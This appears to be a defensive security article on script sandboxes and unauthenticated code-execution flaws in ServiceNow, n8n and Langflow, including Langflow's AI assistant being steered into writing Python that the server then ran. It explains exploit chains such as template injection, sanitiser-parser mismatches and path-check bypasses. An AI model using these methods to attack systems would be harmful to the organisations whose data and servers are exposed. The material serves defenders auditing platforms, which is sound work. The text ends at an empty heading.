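# Script sandboxes in enterprise AI and workflow platforms: how attackers who have not logged in reach code execution, and how to build and judge the defences

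## What enterprise AI platforms run, and what their sandboxes should hold

Organisations use low-code platforms to build their own business applications, mostly by filling in forms and arranging ready-made parts on a screen. Workflow platforms have a narrower purpose, which is to let users chain steps together so that an event in one system, such as the arrival of a new employee's record, sets off actions in others. Companies use both to handle leave requests and support tickets, set up accounts for new staff, and move data between programs that are not otherwise connected. Many of these products now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and calls tools to carry it out.

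Companies eventually need rules that a platform's ready-made parts cannot express. For example, a company may want any request for more than ten days' leave to go to a department head, except in December, when it should go to the personnel office. An administrator writes a few lines of script for this rule, and the platform stores them and runs them on its own server whenever a request comes in. Some platforms allow much more extensive customisation. According to the security firm Searchlight Cyber's *Chaining Three Bugs to Access All Your ServiceNow Data* (2024), ServiceNow's server consults database tables to decide how to answer most web requests, and customers can write their own endpoints (addresses to which other programs send requests) in JavaScript. Scripts also appear in places that do not look like code. Page templates can contain them, and ServiceNow documents a list filter that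 runs a small script on the server to find the tasks assigned to a user's own groups.

AI agents use the same parts. In n8n, an agent's tools are ordinary workflow steps. n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* directs users to connect the standard web-request step to the agent as a tool, and to attach a Postgres or MySQL tool if the agent needs a database. The agent then reaches company data through the same connections as a hand-made workflow. Some platforms also run code that a model has written. Corgea's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation* describes an assistant that drafted Python components for users and then ran them on the server to check them. Model output is therefore another source of untrusted script, since anyone who could use the assistant and steer what the model wrote could run Python on the server.

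### Three platforms

ServiceNow is a platform that large organisations use for personnel management, automated workflows and internal knowledge bases. The company now markets it as the ServiceNow AI Platform. It stores almost everything, including user accounts, pages and configuration, in tables, and access rules control who can see or change a table, a row or a single field. Most customers use a hosted instance, which ServiceNow runs in its cloud, but some run and patch a self-hosted one. Hosted instances are usually reachable from the internet, which was one of Searchlight Cyber's reasons for studying them.

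n8n is an open source workflow automation platform. A user draws a workflow as a chain of "nodes", each of which does one thing, and can write code in two places: in a Code node, which takes JavaScript or Python, and in short expressions inside the fields of other nodes. The two run differently. According to skills.sh's *n8n Code Nodes*, a guide to building n8n workflows, Code nodes run in a sandboxed runtime while expressions run inside the main n8n process. The guide puts the cost of the same logic at roughly 600 milliseconds in a Code node and 2 in an expression. Those figures are anecdotal, but a gap of anything like that size gives designers a strong reason to keep small scripts close to the server's core.

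Langflow is a tool for building and deploying AI agents and workflows. Its users connect components into a "flow" and can write new components in Python in the interface's code editor. Langflow's *Security* describes the interface as a code execution platform and states that the code has full access to the server process, its files and its network.

### Evaluators, sandboxes and escapes

An evaluator is the part of a platform that runs text as a script, template or expression. Most platforms have several. A sandbox is a restricted setting in which an evaluator runs untrusted code, and a sandbox escape is when code runs outside those restrictions. A flaw is pre-authentication if a guest, meaning someone who has not logged in, can reach it.

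Remote code execution means running code of one's own choice on someone else's system over a network. The code may run inside the platform, where it can do what the platform's own functions allow, such as reading records, changing settings and creating users. It may also run on the host machine, where it can open files, start other programs and connect to neighbouring computers. The separation between the two depends on the product. It is considerable on ServiceNow but can vanish on n8n. Rapid7 lists a flaw in n8n's expression evaluator that let an attacker with an account run code with the privileges of the n8n process and go on to operate the underlying system. Langflow's component code has host access from the start.

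A sandbox on a workflow platform has to protect more than the server, because the platform also stores credentials for the other systems it logs in to. According to n8n's *Set up task runners*, anyone who can edit a workflow could read the database, the encryption key, the stored credentials and the server's environment variables if the instance runs user code without n8n's separate "task runner" processes, or with those processes in their weaker, internal mode. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on a bypass of the restrictions in Langflow's Python component lists similar data, plus the keys for paid AI services. An attacker who reads these credentials and keys can use them elsewhere, and patching the platform does not revoke them.

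### ServiceNow's two layers

Two layers of restriction surround scripts on ServiceNow, and people call both of them "the sandbox", which makes advisories hard to read.

The general layer applies to every script, including an administrator's. ServiceNow's server is a Java program, and its JavaScript runs inside it. Searchlight Cyber's *Smashing the ServiceNow Sandbox* (2026) describes the layer as an allow list of functions combined with strict control over which Java classes a script may create. The firm's 2024 account adds that helper classes that touch files work only within approved directories, and that SecurityManager, a control built into the Java runtime, is a last barrier against reading or writing outside the customer's own directory.

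Those measures exist because hosted customers share machines. They keep one customer's scripts away from another customer's data and from the underlying computer, and Searchlight Cyber considers them strong. They do very little for a customer whose instance is under attack. A script inside the general layer can read configuration files and most tables, and can send commands into the customer's network, so the firm equates running code there with having administrator access. Scripts need such broad access because administrators use them to run the platform.

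The stricter layer, which ServiceNow calls the script sandbox, is for scripts that clients send to the server. According to ServiceNow's *Script sandbox environment*, the server checks each incoming script and sends trusted ones to the ordinary JavaScript engine and untrusted ones to the script sandbox. Untrusted scripts arrive either in the filter and query parameters of URLs or through a system call that a browser uses to have the server run a script and return the result. ServiceNow's example of a script in a URL is a logged-out user following a link with a script in its filter. The design therefore lets logged-out users reach a script evaluator, and the script sandbox has to make that safe.

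A script inside the sandbox cannot insert, update or delete data, or make certain calls, mostly those that deal directly with the database. It can call only the business rules (server scripts tied to records) and shared libraries that are marked as callable from the sandbox. In its own experiments, Searchlight Cyber also found that tables were read-only under restrictive access rules, that the few remaining Java classes were of no use to an attacker, and that a script could neither define a function nor turn text into new code. On a sensibly configured instance, a guest whose code stayed within these limits could not read any data from the tables.

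However, the shared libraries run outside the script sandbox, and the escape that Searchlight Cyber found in 2026 went through them. ServiceNow has since introduced a much smaller scripting language, Guarded Script, for guests. Anyone who inherits an older instance should also check that the script sandbox is turned on, because ServiceNow documents it as a setting and none of the restrictions apply without it.

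### What an attacker gains

A guest who gets from the stricter layer into the general one effectively gains an administrator's powers. The 2026 escape let Searchlight Cyber pull data from any table and create administrator accounts. At many companies, that alone would expose personnel records.

The damage can also spread into the customer's own network through the MID Server (Management, Instrumentation, and Discovery). ServiceNow's *MID Server* defines it as a Java application that runs on a server in the customer's local network and moves data between the instance and other applications and data sources. Searchlight Cyber calls it a proxy server. Customers install one because a hosted instance runs in ServiceNow's cloud, while much of the data it needs is on internal machines.

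According to an earlier edition of ServiceNow's *MID Server* page, the MID Server starts all communication itself. It collects jobs from a queue on the instance, runs them, and returns the results to the queue. A firewall that blocks all incoming connections doesn't stop these commands, because they arrive over a connection opened from inside. Administrators of an instance can run commands on its MID Servers by design. An attacker with administrator powers can do the same, and so extend code execution from the platform to a host that belongs to the customer.

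Published severity ratings record this difference, though not prominently. A CVE number identifies a published flaw, and CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10 that analysts compute from set questions about how an attack works and what it damages. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) collects both. NVD's *CVE-2026-6875 Detail* (2026) gives the escape just described a score of 9.5, which ServiceNow assigned. The attack works over the network, needs no login or action by another user, and is rated high in complexity. The potential damage is rated high for both the platform and the systems connected to it. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-0542* (2026) lists an earlier ServiceNow flaw at 9.2, with the same ratings except that damage to connected systems is "none". Whether an attacker can get beyond the platform changes the score by only 0.3 points, so a defender who sorts flaws by score alone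 will miss the difference.

Neither score shows whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a separate catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

### A route in and a way out

A compromise this serious takes two separate failures. A guest must be able to send a request whose text reaches an evaluator, and that text must be able to escape the sandbox in which the evaluator runs it. CVE-2026-6875 combined the two. If the sandbox had held, the guest's script could have done almost nothing. The escape alone would have been useful only to people who could already submit scripts.

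ServiceNow cannot rely on closing the routes by which guests' input reaches the script evaluator, because there are too many. Searchlight Cyber found guests' input flowing into the platform's query functions throughout the code, and any of those places could carry a script to the evaluator. The sandbox therefore has to provide most of the protection, and it has had problems. In August 2026 ServiceNow patched four more flaws, three of them with the maximum score of 10.0, according to The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026). *CVE-2026-6876* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another sandbox escape that guests can use and gives its publication date as 27 August.

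A sandbox escape in n8n required the attacker to log in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27495 Detail*, a user with permission to create or modify workflows could break out of the task runner's JavaScript sandbox. If the runner was in internal mode, then the default, this could lead to a full compromise, because an internal runner uses the same operating-system account as n8n. The login requirement reduces the number of possible attackers, but a resentful employee or someone with a stolen password could still exploit the flaw.

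The opposite case, where an attacker can reach the sandbox but not escape it, is harder to identify from public records. NVD's *CVE-2026-0542 Detail* describes a guest running code "within the ServiceNow Sandbox", but leaves unclear whether the code stayed there. The wording suggests it did, but ServiceNow rated the damage to the platform as high, which code confined to the stricter layer should not be able to cause. The phrase may refer to the general layer, or the isolation may have failed in a way the description omits.

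Langflow's Shareable Playground lets anyone with a link run a flow without logging in. Before version 1.9.2, as OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) explains, the server also accepted Python code from that visitor as a replacement for the code in the flow's components, and ran it. The code did not run in a sandbox, so being able to submit it was enough to execute it. According to Langflow's *Block custom components*, Langflow now runs its own copy of each component by default when a guest starts a flow, and from version 1.13.2 only superusers may write component code unless the operator decides otherwise. Both changes restrict who can get code to the evaluator, but they don't confine the code once it runs.

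Langflow has also begun to offer confinement, but only for part of what it executes. Langflow's *Sandbox backends* describes an option to run the Python Interpreter component in a small virtual machine; the default is no isolation. The option does not cover custom components, because the server compiles and executes their code in its own process before it calls any sandbox. An operator could therefore turn the option on and still be running other people's Python alongside the server's credentials. Anyone judging a platform has to check, for each evaluator, who can send it text and what confines that text when it runs.

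## Finding the routes from an anonymous request to a script evaluator

To learn who can send text to an evaluator, a defender needs a list of everything a guest can reach and where each input ends up. Vendors cannot supply a complete list, because customers build many of the public pages themselves.

### Making the inventory

A defender can start the list with addresses. In an open source product such as n8n or Langflow, these are in the code that registers the web server's pages and interfaces. ServiceNow keeps customers' own endpoints in tables that an administrator can search. Web server logs often add a few forgotten ones. The defender can then add what users have published, such as forms, chat pages, shared flows and webhooks (addresses that start a workflow when another system sends a message). These published items can differ a great deal between two instances of the same version.

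Some entry points do not look as if they could accept code. In August 2026 ServiceNow fixed one flaw in a data interface and another in the image upload for system settings, according to Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow」に複数のクリティカル脆弱性* (2026). The first let guests run code under certain conditions. The second let them create or change data and possibly raise their own privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026) includes ServiceNow's statement that it knew of no exploitation of the upload flaw.

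The defender should then request each address on a test copy while logged out and record what the server returns, because the settings do not always match what the server does. The defender should repeat the test after each upgrade, because an upgrade can open an interface that used to be closed.

For each address that responds, the defender lists everything the visitor controls, including form fields, cookies, file names, the declared format of the request, and optional fields that the platform's own pages never send. For example, Tenable's *CVE-2026-33309* describes a Langflow flaw in which the server checked a file name in one part of a request but not in another, so a logged-in attacker could write files anywhere on the host and then run code.

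The next step is to trace each input to its final use. The server may display it, compare it with another value, use it in a database query, use it to locate a file, or run it. The trace has to continue past storage, because another part of the platform may later read the stored text and run it. It also has to continue past any AI model, because the server may run code the model generates.

These traces can be long. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), a copy of the GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-33017, sets one out in ten steps. The visitor's data passes through functions that build a graph, add its parts and create its components. The server runs some of that data as Python only at the tenth step, so a reader who stopped after the first two or three functions would have seen nothing alarming.

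Tracing backward from the evaluator therefore helps as well. Defenders search the code for every place that compiles or runs text, list the functions that call it, then list the callers of those functions, and continue until they reach a public address or find no more callers. The same advisory shows that CVE-2026-33017 and an earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, began at different addresses but both ended in `exec`, the built-in Python function that runs text as a program. Searching for every use of `exec` after the earlier flaw was found might well have revealed the later one. However, backward tracing can easily miss evaluators inside third-party libraries.

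The reviewer marks every route that ends in an evaluator and records who can use it, what sandbox surrounds the evaluator, and which operating-system account the code would run under. The reviewer should use a separate mark for routes that could let a guest obtain a session, change a user's record or read the server's files, because these can lead to all the evaluators behind the login even though they may not run anything themselves. Customers of a hosted product usually cannot read its code, so they can list the routes and test them while logged out, but must ask the vendor about the rest.

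### How an input becomes code

A few design faults recur in the published cases. One is a data field whose value can also be code. Suppose a platform lets managers save filters for lists, such as "starts after 1 June". It also accepts formulas such as `=today+30`, so that managers don't have to edit the date every month. A single function reads the value and evaluates any formula in it. Later, a developer builds a public page of job vacancies with a date filter and reuses that function. Visitors can now make the server evaluate formulas, which nobody intended. Ordinary testing will not reveal this, because the page's date picker only sends dates.

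ServiceNow's query values provided this kind of route to its script sandbox. The August flaw in its data interface, CVE-2026-18885, may be another example, since guests could run code through an interface meant for fetching data. Langflow had such a route for logged-in users. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes a fault in how the server evaluated flow templates, which let a user bypass the setting that disables custom components and run commands on the host.

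Checking functions are dangerous when they run the code they are meant to check. A program can test whether Python text is grammatical by parsing it, which works out its structure without running it. But developers often want to know more, such as whether a new component has the right outputs, and the easiest way to find out is to load the component. Loading it runs code, because Python creates functions and classes by executing the lines that define them. Python also executes any other statements at the outermost level of the text, all before the check returns "valid" or "invalid".

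A public feature can also let a guest replace the flow it is supposed to run. When an owner shares a flow, guests should be able to send it a question and get an answer. In an editor, the owner needs to test changes before saving them, so the browser can send the server a full copy of the flow. If the public feature uses the same code and accepts the same copy, a guest can send a different flow and the server will run it instead.

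The last kind of route takes two steps. The anonymous attacker first gets hold of a user's session through a flaw or an insecure setting, then uses a feature that is designed to run code for logged-in users and may have no flaw itself.

### Langflow's record

Langflow has had all of these faults. CVE-2025-3248 was in the function that checks a component's code. According to GCVE's *Langflow &lt; 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE* (2025), versions before 1.3.0 let anyone call that function over the network without logging in and use it to run code of their choice. Naveen Sunkavally of the security firm Horizon3.ai found the flaw, and its record appeared on 7 April 2025. On 5 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Langflow's developers fixed it by requiring a login.

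CVE-2026-33017 followed in March 2026. The server was meant to let guests run public flows, but it also accepted an optional field containing a whole flow, including its components and Python code, and ran that instead of the stored one. An attacker needed the identifier of one public flow, which appears in shared links. The person who reported the flaw tested version 1.7.3, and the submitted code ran in all six attempts. It ran while the server was still assembling the flow, so a control that acted only when a flow started would have been too late.

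The records disagree about which version of Langflow fixed CVE-2026-33017. The release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe, while the maintainers' own advisory named 1.9.0. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the security firm JFrog, report in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. They ran a public exploit against its Python package and official container image, and it worked on both. The maintainers confirmed that 1.9.0 was the fixed version, but as of 26 March they had not released it, so the only fixed copy was a development build. CISA had already listed the flaw as exploited.

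GitHub corrected its entry to give 1.8.2 as the last affected version. Langflow's developers then released 1.8.3 and 1.8.4, and OSV's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) lists both as affected too, with 1.9.0 as the fix. An operator on 1.8.4 who relied on the GitHub entry would probably have wrongly believed they were safe. The dates vary because each database gives the day it published its own entry: 17 March for GitHub, 20 March for NVD and 29 June for the Python database that OSV draws on. Guests could still supply replacement code in 1.9.0 through a flaw in the Shareable Playground, CVE-2026-48519, which lasted until 1.9.2.

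INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), published on 17 July, describes the same checking function still passing users' Python straight to `exec`, without a sandbox, in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. Any logged-in user could run commands with the full privileges of the server. Some of these versions were also affected by CVE-2025-3248, so versions from 1.0.0 up to 1.3.0 ran the code for anyone, while later affected versions ran it for anyone with an account.

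Corgea's *Langflow affected by Remote Code Execution via validate_code() exec()* places CVE-2026-0770 in the same checking function and describes it as needing no login, with the code running as root, the most powerful account on the host. That seems to contradict both the 2025 fix and INCIBE's entry. A likely explanation is Langflow's auto-login setting, which gives any visitor a superuser's session without a password, so a guest meets the login requirement automatically. The setting was on by default when the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 appeared. Neither Corgea's entry nor INCIBE's mentions it, so this remains a guess, and operators should test their own instances while logged out.

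CVE-2026-33873 has the same design flaw as the 2025 fault, except that a language model wrote the code. Langflow's assistant drafted a component at a user's request, and the server then validated the draft. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* explains that validation included creating an object from the generated class, which ran the model's Python on the server. An attacker needed access to the assistant and some influence over what the model wrote. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-82* (2026) dates the flaw to 27 March and lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

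That fix did not end the problem either. IBM, which now publishes Langflow's security bulletins, reported on 28 October 2026 that a low-privileged user could get the assistant to produce and submit component code containing operating-system commands. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) lists this as CVE-2026-110193, alongside two flaws that needed no account and scored 9.8. One let guests run code on the server, and the other let them bypass security checks because of faulty authentication. The bulletin covers versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and offers no workaround. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) gives 1.13.0 as the version that fixes the two critical flaws.

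Several other flaws appeared between these. IBM's advisory of 24 August included CVE-2026-19286, in the interface through which AI agents from different systems communicate. Guests could run code if the operator had turned the interface on and published an agent that required no login. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, which also let guests run Python. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-93674* (2026) lists a critical command-injection flaw in versions up to 1.12.2.

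### Why a login check did not end the series

The 2025 fix for CVE-2025-3248 added a login check to one route to `exec`. This was sensible because guests have no reason to check component code, but it left the function itself unchanged and did not protect other routes. People were still looking for unpatched copies on 22 July 2026, when the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy servers to observe attacks, recorded 32 connections that tried to exploit the flaw.

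Some of those routes could not require a login, because public flows exist so that people without accounts can use them. The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 makes this point when comparing the flaw with the earlier one, and recommends deleting the field that carried the replacement flow so that the server runs only the stored flow. Visitors can still send questions.

Langflow's auto-login setting is convenient for one person trying the product on a laptop, but on a server that other people can reach, it cancels every login check in the product. With auto-login on, a guest could become a superuser, create a public flow and then attack it, so having no public flows did not protect an instance. CyAN's *Week 34* (2026) describes a further flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which attackers used to go from auto-login to running code on the server. By 21 August, exploits were public and attackers were using them.

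Where the login worked, it kept out guests, but logged-in users had far more power than they should have had. Someone with permission to edit their own flows could take over the server and the credentials their colleagues had stored on it. IBM did try to limit what logged-in users could run, but users found ways around the limits, as with the flow-template flaw. Another flaw from the same August advisory, CVE-2026-18729, let a user with few privileges bypass a protected input path and run code.

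Tenable's entry on the file-name flaw describes the same habit in code outside the evaluators. Langflow's developers had patched an earlier file-writing flaw by adding a check where web requests arrive. The storage code still wrote files to any location the caller specified, and a file name that arrived by a different route avoided the check. This kind of check works only if the developers find every route, which is hard in a product that adds features as quickly as Langflow does. The more durable repair is in the function that performs the dangerous operation. Storage code can refuse any location outside its own directory, and a function that checks code can parse it without running it, or run it in a confined process.

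### Ni8mare: from a public form to an administrator's session

n8n's CVE-2026-21858, which its discoverers named Ni8mare, is the two-step kind. Attias (2026), in *Ni8mare*, writing for the security firm Cyera, traces it to n8n's public forms. n8n has one routine for reading uploaded files and another for reading other requests. The upload routine saves each file in a temporary place that the server chooses, and leaves a note of the location for later steps. The form code trusted that note without checking which routine had handled the request. A visitor could have the other routine handle it and write the note themselves, and n8n would then fetch one of its own files as though the visitor had uploaded it.

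Being able to read files was enough to log in. Self-hosted instances of the kind Attias studied keep their user records and session-signing key on the same disk, and someone with both can forge a valid administrator's session. Attias then ran a command on the host through a standard workflow step for running commands, so there was no sandbox to escape. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) describes a second exploit published the same day, which used a flaw in n8n's expressions for the final stage. A patch for the expression flaw would have stopped that exploit but not Attias's.

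Attias estimates that the flaw affected 100,000 servers worldwide, but gives no method. The number open to attack was probably lower, because an instance also needed a suitable form. According to n8n's *Security Advisory*, an instance was vulnerable if it had an active workflow that began with a form and ended by returning a file to the visitor. n8n first thought the form needed a file-upload field, then found forms without one were vulnerable too. Even the corrected description looks too narrow, because Attias's demonstration retrieved the stolen files through a chat page connected to the same workflow.

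n8n published a tool that scans an instance for vulnerable workflows. It is a useful aid to an inventory, but given the history of the criteria, a clean result is weak evidence of safety on an unpatched version. The affected versions are 1.65 to 1.120.4. n8n released the fix, 1.121.0, on 18 November 2025, nine days after Cyera's report, and announced the flaw only on 7 January 2026. It explained the delay as a way to let customers update before attackers learned of the problem. Customers who saw no urgency in a routine release in November then had a public exploit to deal with on the day of the announcement.

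Anyone who stopped at 1.121.0 still needed to upgrade. Rapid7 lists another flaw, CVE-2026-21877, that let logged-in users run code on versions below 1.121.3. Attias also recommends requiring a login on every form and keeping n8n off the internet where possible. A login on the form would have kept guests from using this route, but many forms are meant to collect information from people without accounts, such as job applicants.

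### ServiceNow's June 2026 exposure

In the ServiceNow incident of June 2026, an interface on some instances answered queries about table data without requiring a login, so the attacker needed neither a script nor a sandbox escape. CPO Magazine quotes Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes login software, as saying that there "wasn't any" authentication.

On 5 June ServiceNow changed the interface on hosted instances so that only logged-in users could call it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The problem affected customers on the platform's Australia release and those on earlier releases who had made certain configuration changes. ServiceNow found that queries had succeeded against some customers, starting on 2 June. It had received a similar report through its bug bounty programme on 22 April. A Reddit user claimed that the company had known since 7 April and had classed the issue as non-urgent.

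Accounts of who made the queries differ. Sawyer and Veall (2026), in *ServiceNow Security Incident*, referred to attackers, while ServiceNow concluded on 10 June that the activity came from security researchers and from customers' own research. Cory Michal of the security firm AppOmni advised some caution, telling SC Media that at least one system linked to the activity also seemed to have targeted other companies' cloud products. Hackread's *ServiceNow Discloses Security Incident Exposing Customer Data* notes that ServiceNow had not publicly confirmed what data the queries returned.

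Even a perfect script sandbox would not have prevented this exposure, because the platform's own code fetched the data. An inventory of evaluators alone would have missed the interface. For any public address that leads to a database query, defenders should also record whether a logged-out request returns rows, and from which tables. Customers could have found the exposure with this test, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that hosted customers could not close it themselves. He added that the server logged the requests under the Guest account, where they look like routine traffic.

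The table sets out the main cases in the terms of the inventory.

| Case | Login needed | What the input was taken for | Evaluator reached | Sandbox present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | No | Component code to check | Python, in the server process | No |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | No | A public flow to run | Python, in the server process | No |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0770 | No, according to Corgea; auto-login may explain this | Component code to check | Python, running as root | No |
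| Langflow, CVE-2026-8481 | Yes, any account | Component code to check | Python, in the server process | No |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33873 | Yes, with access to the assistant | A request to the assistant, then the model's draft to validate | Python, on the server | No |
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare) | No, if the form is public | The server's own record of an uploaded file | None directly; host commands once the attacker has an administrator's session | No |
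| ServiceNow, June 2026 | No | A query for table data | None | Not involved |

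## Checking the template engine

Most of the inputs in a defender's inventory end up on a page, as when a visitor types a name and the server displays it. On many platforms, the software that assembles the page also evaluates expressions, so displaying text can be less safe than it seems.

A template engine produces pages, emails and documents from a template, which is a text containing placeholders. *Template Engines*, a paper on code execution through this kind of software, describes how the engine replaces the placeholders with data. For example, an engine can produce a thousand different emails from the template "Dear {first name}, we have approved your leave". In many engines, a placeholder can also hold a calculation, a loop or a call to one of the platform's functions.

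An engine therefore receives a template, whose instructions it carries out, and data, which it only inserts. Kettle's *Server-Side Template Injection* illustrates the difference with marketing software that sends bulk email. The software gives the engine a fixed greeting as the template and each recipient's name as data. A name that looks like an instruction does no harm, because the engine looks for instructions only in the template. But if the software lets its users write the greeting, their text becomes the template, and the engine carries out any instructions in it.

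Developers can also introduce template injection by accident. A developer may join the word "Dear" to the recipient's name and pass the result to the engine as a template. Ordinary names produce the same email as they would if passed to the template as data, so ordinary tests pass. Security testers can miss the fault too, because template languages use symbols that rarely appear in normal web text. Testers who do notice something often see only that the page repeats their markup, and they report cross-site scripting, a flaw that runs code in another visitor's browser. Kettle warns that this can be a symptom of template injection, which is more serious because it runs code on the server.

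### How a second pass turns text into instructions

Some engines process each page twice, for example to settle the layout first and fill in live figures afterwards. This makes it possible for text to enter as data and become an instruction later. In an invented language, suppose that the engine obeys anything marked `1:` in the first pass and anything marked `2:` in the second. A designer writes this page:

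```
Line 1:  Hello, {1: visitor name}
Line 2:  Open requests: {2: count requests}
```

A visitor enters the name Ana. In the first pass, the engine fills in line 1 and leaves line 2 alone:

```
Line 1:  Hello, Ana
Line 2:  Open requests: {2: count requests}
```

In the second pass, it counts the requests and the page is finished:

```
Line 1:  Hello, Ana
Line 2:  Open requests: 14
```

The next visitor enters `{2: list salaries}` as a name. The first pass treats this as plain text, as it should, and copies it into the page:

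```
Line 1:  Hello, {2: list salaries}
Line 2:  Open requests: {2: count requests}
```

Both lines now contain a second-pass instruction. The designer wrote one and the visitor wrote the other, but the engine has kept no record of that, so it obeys both:

```
Line 1:  Hello, 41000, 52500, 67000
Line 2:  Open requests: 14
```

Checking the visitor's name for first-pass instructions would have found nothing. The engine could instead alter every `2:` marker in visitors' text before inserting it, but that works only if the developers know every spelling the second pass accepts and make the change everywhere visitors' text enters a page. It is safer to insert the text as data during the last pass, because the engine will not read the page for instructions again.

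### ServiceNow's two phases

ServiceNow's pages go through two such passes, which the company calls phases. The pages are XML templates, which mark their parts with named tags much as HTML does, and they are based on the open source library Apache Jelly. According to Searchlight Cyber, the server inserts visitors' values in the first phase and evaluates the whole page again in the second.

ServiceNow's developers knew about the danger, so they had the server alter second-phase markers in visitors' input to stop them working as instructions. Adam Kues, who studied the platform for the security firm Assetnote, now part of Searchlight Cyber, thought this defence looked flaky but found it "incredibly difficult to bypass". He got past it after about a month's work by combining several smaller faults, each of which arose because the developers had assumed something that was usually, but not always,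 true.

The first assumption was that outsiders could not set the page's internal variables. Template authors used one prefix for internal variables and another for values from web requests, but the server did not enforce this convention. It turned every parameter in a web address into a template variable, whatever its name. If the page did not set that variable itself, the visitor's value remained. The page title was one such variable. The template that displays it is part of every page's header, including the login page's, and it turns off the escaping that normally makes markup harmless.

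Because escaping was off, the title went through a sanitiser, a program that removes dangerous markup. The sanitiser parsed the title as HTML and allowed an element whose contents HTML does not treat as tags. The template parser read the same title as XML, in which that element has no special meaning, so it found working tags inside. The developers had assumed that anything the sanitiser treated as plain text would also be plain text to the template engine. Kues thought a sanitiser should not allow this element anyway, but the difference between the two parsers opened a way to the server, and testing either one alone would not have revealed it.

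A guest could now put tags into the template, but the tags still did nothing. The server had disabled second-phase tags in visitors' input, and before the second phase it disconnected first-phase tags from the code behind them. A guest might try to restore that connection, because XML lets a page link a tag's prefix to a set of functions with a short declaration. ServiceNow had two checks against this. The parser blocked any attempt to connect the platform's functions to an unfamiliar prefix, but allowed a familiar one to be reconnected. The other check searched the inserted text for the declaration, but its search pattern matched only one of the spellings XML permits.

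The guest's script then ran in the platform's general layer, with roughly an administrator's powers. A carefully configured instance might still protect some tables from scripts, so Kues wanted to get around those protections by reading the file that holds the database password. A helper class for reading files refused any path through certain directories, including the one with that file.

ServiceNow's code checked the file path before another function removed certain characters from it. The developers had assumed that the server would open the same path they checked. For example, if a check refuses any filename containing "payroll" and a later step deletes hyphens, a request for "pay-roll" passes the check and opens the payroll file. Kues used this weakness to read the database credentials.

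Three CVE numbers cover the chain. CVE-2024-4879 is the template injection, CVE-2024-5217 is the incomplete pattern check in the GlideExpression script (GCVE, *Incomplete Input Validation in GlideExpression Script*, 2024), and CVE-2024-5178 is the flaw in the file filter. WA SOC's *ServiceNow Public Exploitation Campaigns* (2024), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, lists their scores as 9.3, 9.2 and 6.9 respectively.

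The file flaw scored lower partly because an attacker needed to be an administrator. In its account of the attacks that followed, the security firm Resecurity describes the flaw as a way for administrative users to read sensitive files. But the other two flaws gave a guest the powers needed to exploit it. Ranking flaws separately therefore underrates those that become useful once an attacker has access to the system.

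### From disclosure to attacks

Assetnote reported the flaws to ServiceNow on 14 May 2024. TechRadar's *Hackers are targeting unpatched ServiceNow instances that exploit 3 separate year-old vulnerabilities* reports that ServiceNow patched them the same day. This probably refers only to a first update on hosted instances, because Searchlight Cyber dates the patches for two of the flaws to June. GCVE's *Jelly Template Injection Vulnerability in ServiceNow UI Macros* (2024), the public record of the main flaw, appeared on 10 July, and Assetnote published its full account the next day.

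Assetnote's *A Deep Dive into Three ServiceNow Vulnerabilities* (2024) estimates that the flaws affected more than 42,000 instances. Assetnote's podcast, *Surfacing Security*, explains that these were all the instances in the world on the Vancouver and Washington releases. That was the position when Assetnote found the flaws, and by July the number still open to attack was probably much smaller. Censys' *Multiple ServiceNow Server-Side Template Injection Vulnerabilities* (2024) notes that ServiceNow had patched hosted instances automatically, which left mainly the self-hosted ones. Some customers had also opted out of the June patches.

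Other counts were also imprecise. Resecurity found about 300,000 instances on one Chinese search engine for internet-connected machines, but between 13,300 and 23,000 hosts on other such engines. None of these searches could show how many of the machines were vulnerable.

When The Stack covered the flaws in July, nobody had reported an attack, but it expected trouble for self-hosted customers who had not patched. Attacks followed within days. Resecurity saw several groups scan the internet for vulnerable instances as soon as the details were out, and it believes the publication of a working example was the trigger. In the first week the attackers targeted an energy company, a data-centre operator, a software developer and a government agency in the Middle East. Some of these organisations did not know a patch existed. The attackers copied lists of users and their hashed passwords (scrambled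 forms from which the original is hard to recover), but according to Resecurity they failed to crack most of the passwords.

Resecurity also cites Imperva, a seller of web traffic filters, which had seen attempts against more than 6,000 sites, many of them in financial services. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded. On 29 July, CISA added the two critical flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and The Record reports that federal civilian agencies had until 19 August to patch them.

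Attackers were still probing for the flaws in March 2025, eight months after the patches became public and about ten months after Assetnote's report. Stone, of the threat-monitoring firm GreyNoise, reported 48 internet addresses probing for each of the two critical flaws within 24 hours, and 36 probing for the file flaw. More than 70% of the week's sessions were aimed at systems in Israel. The GreyNoise warning is undated, but securityrss.ai (2025) links to TechCrunch's report of it on 20 March.

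### A longer history of template sandboxes

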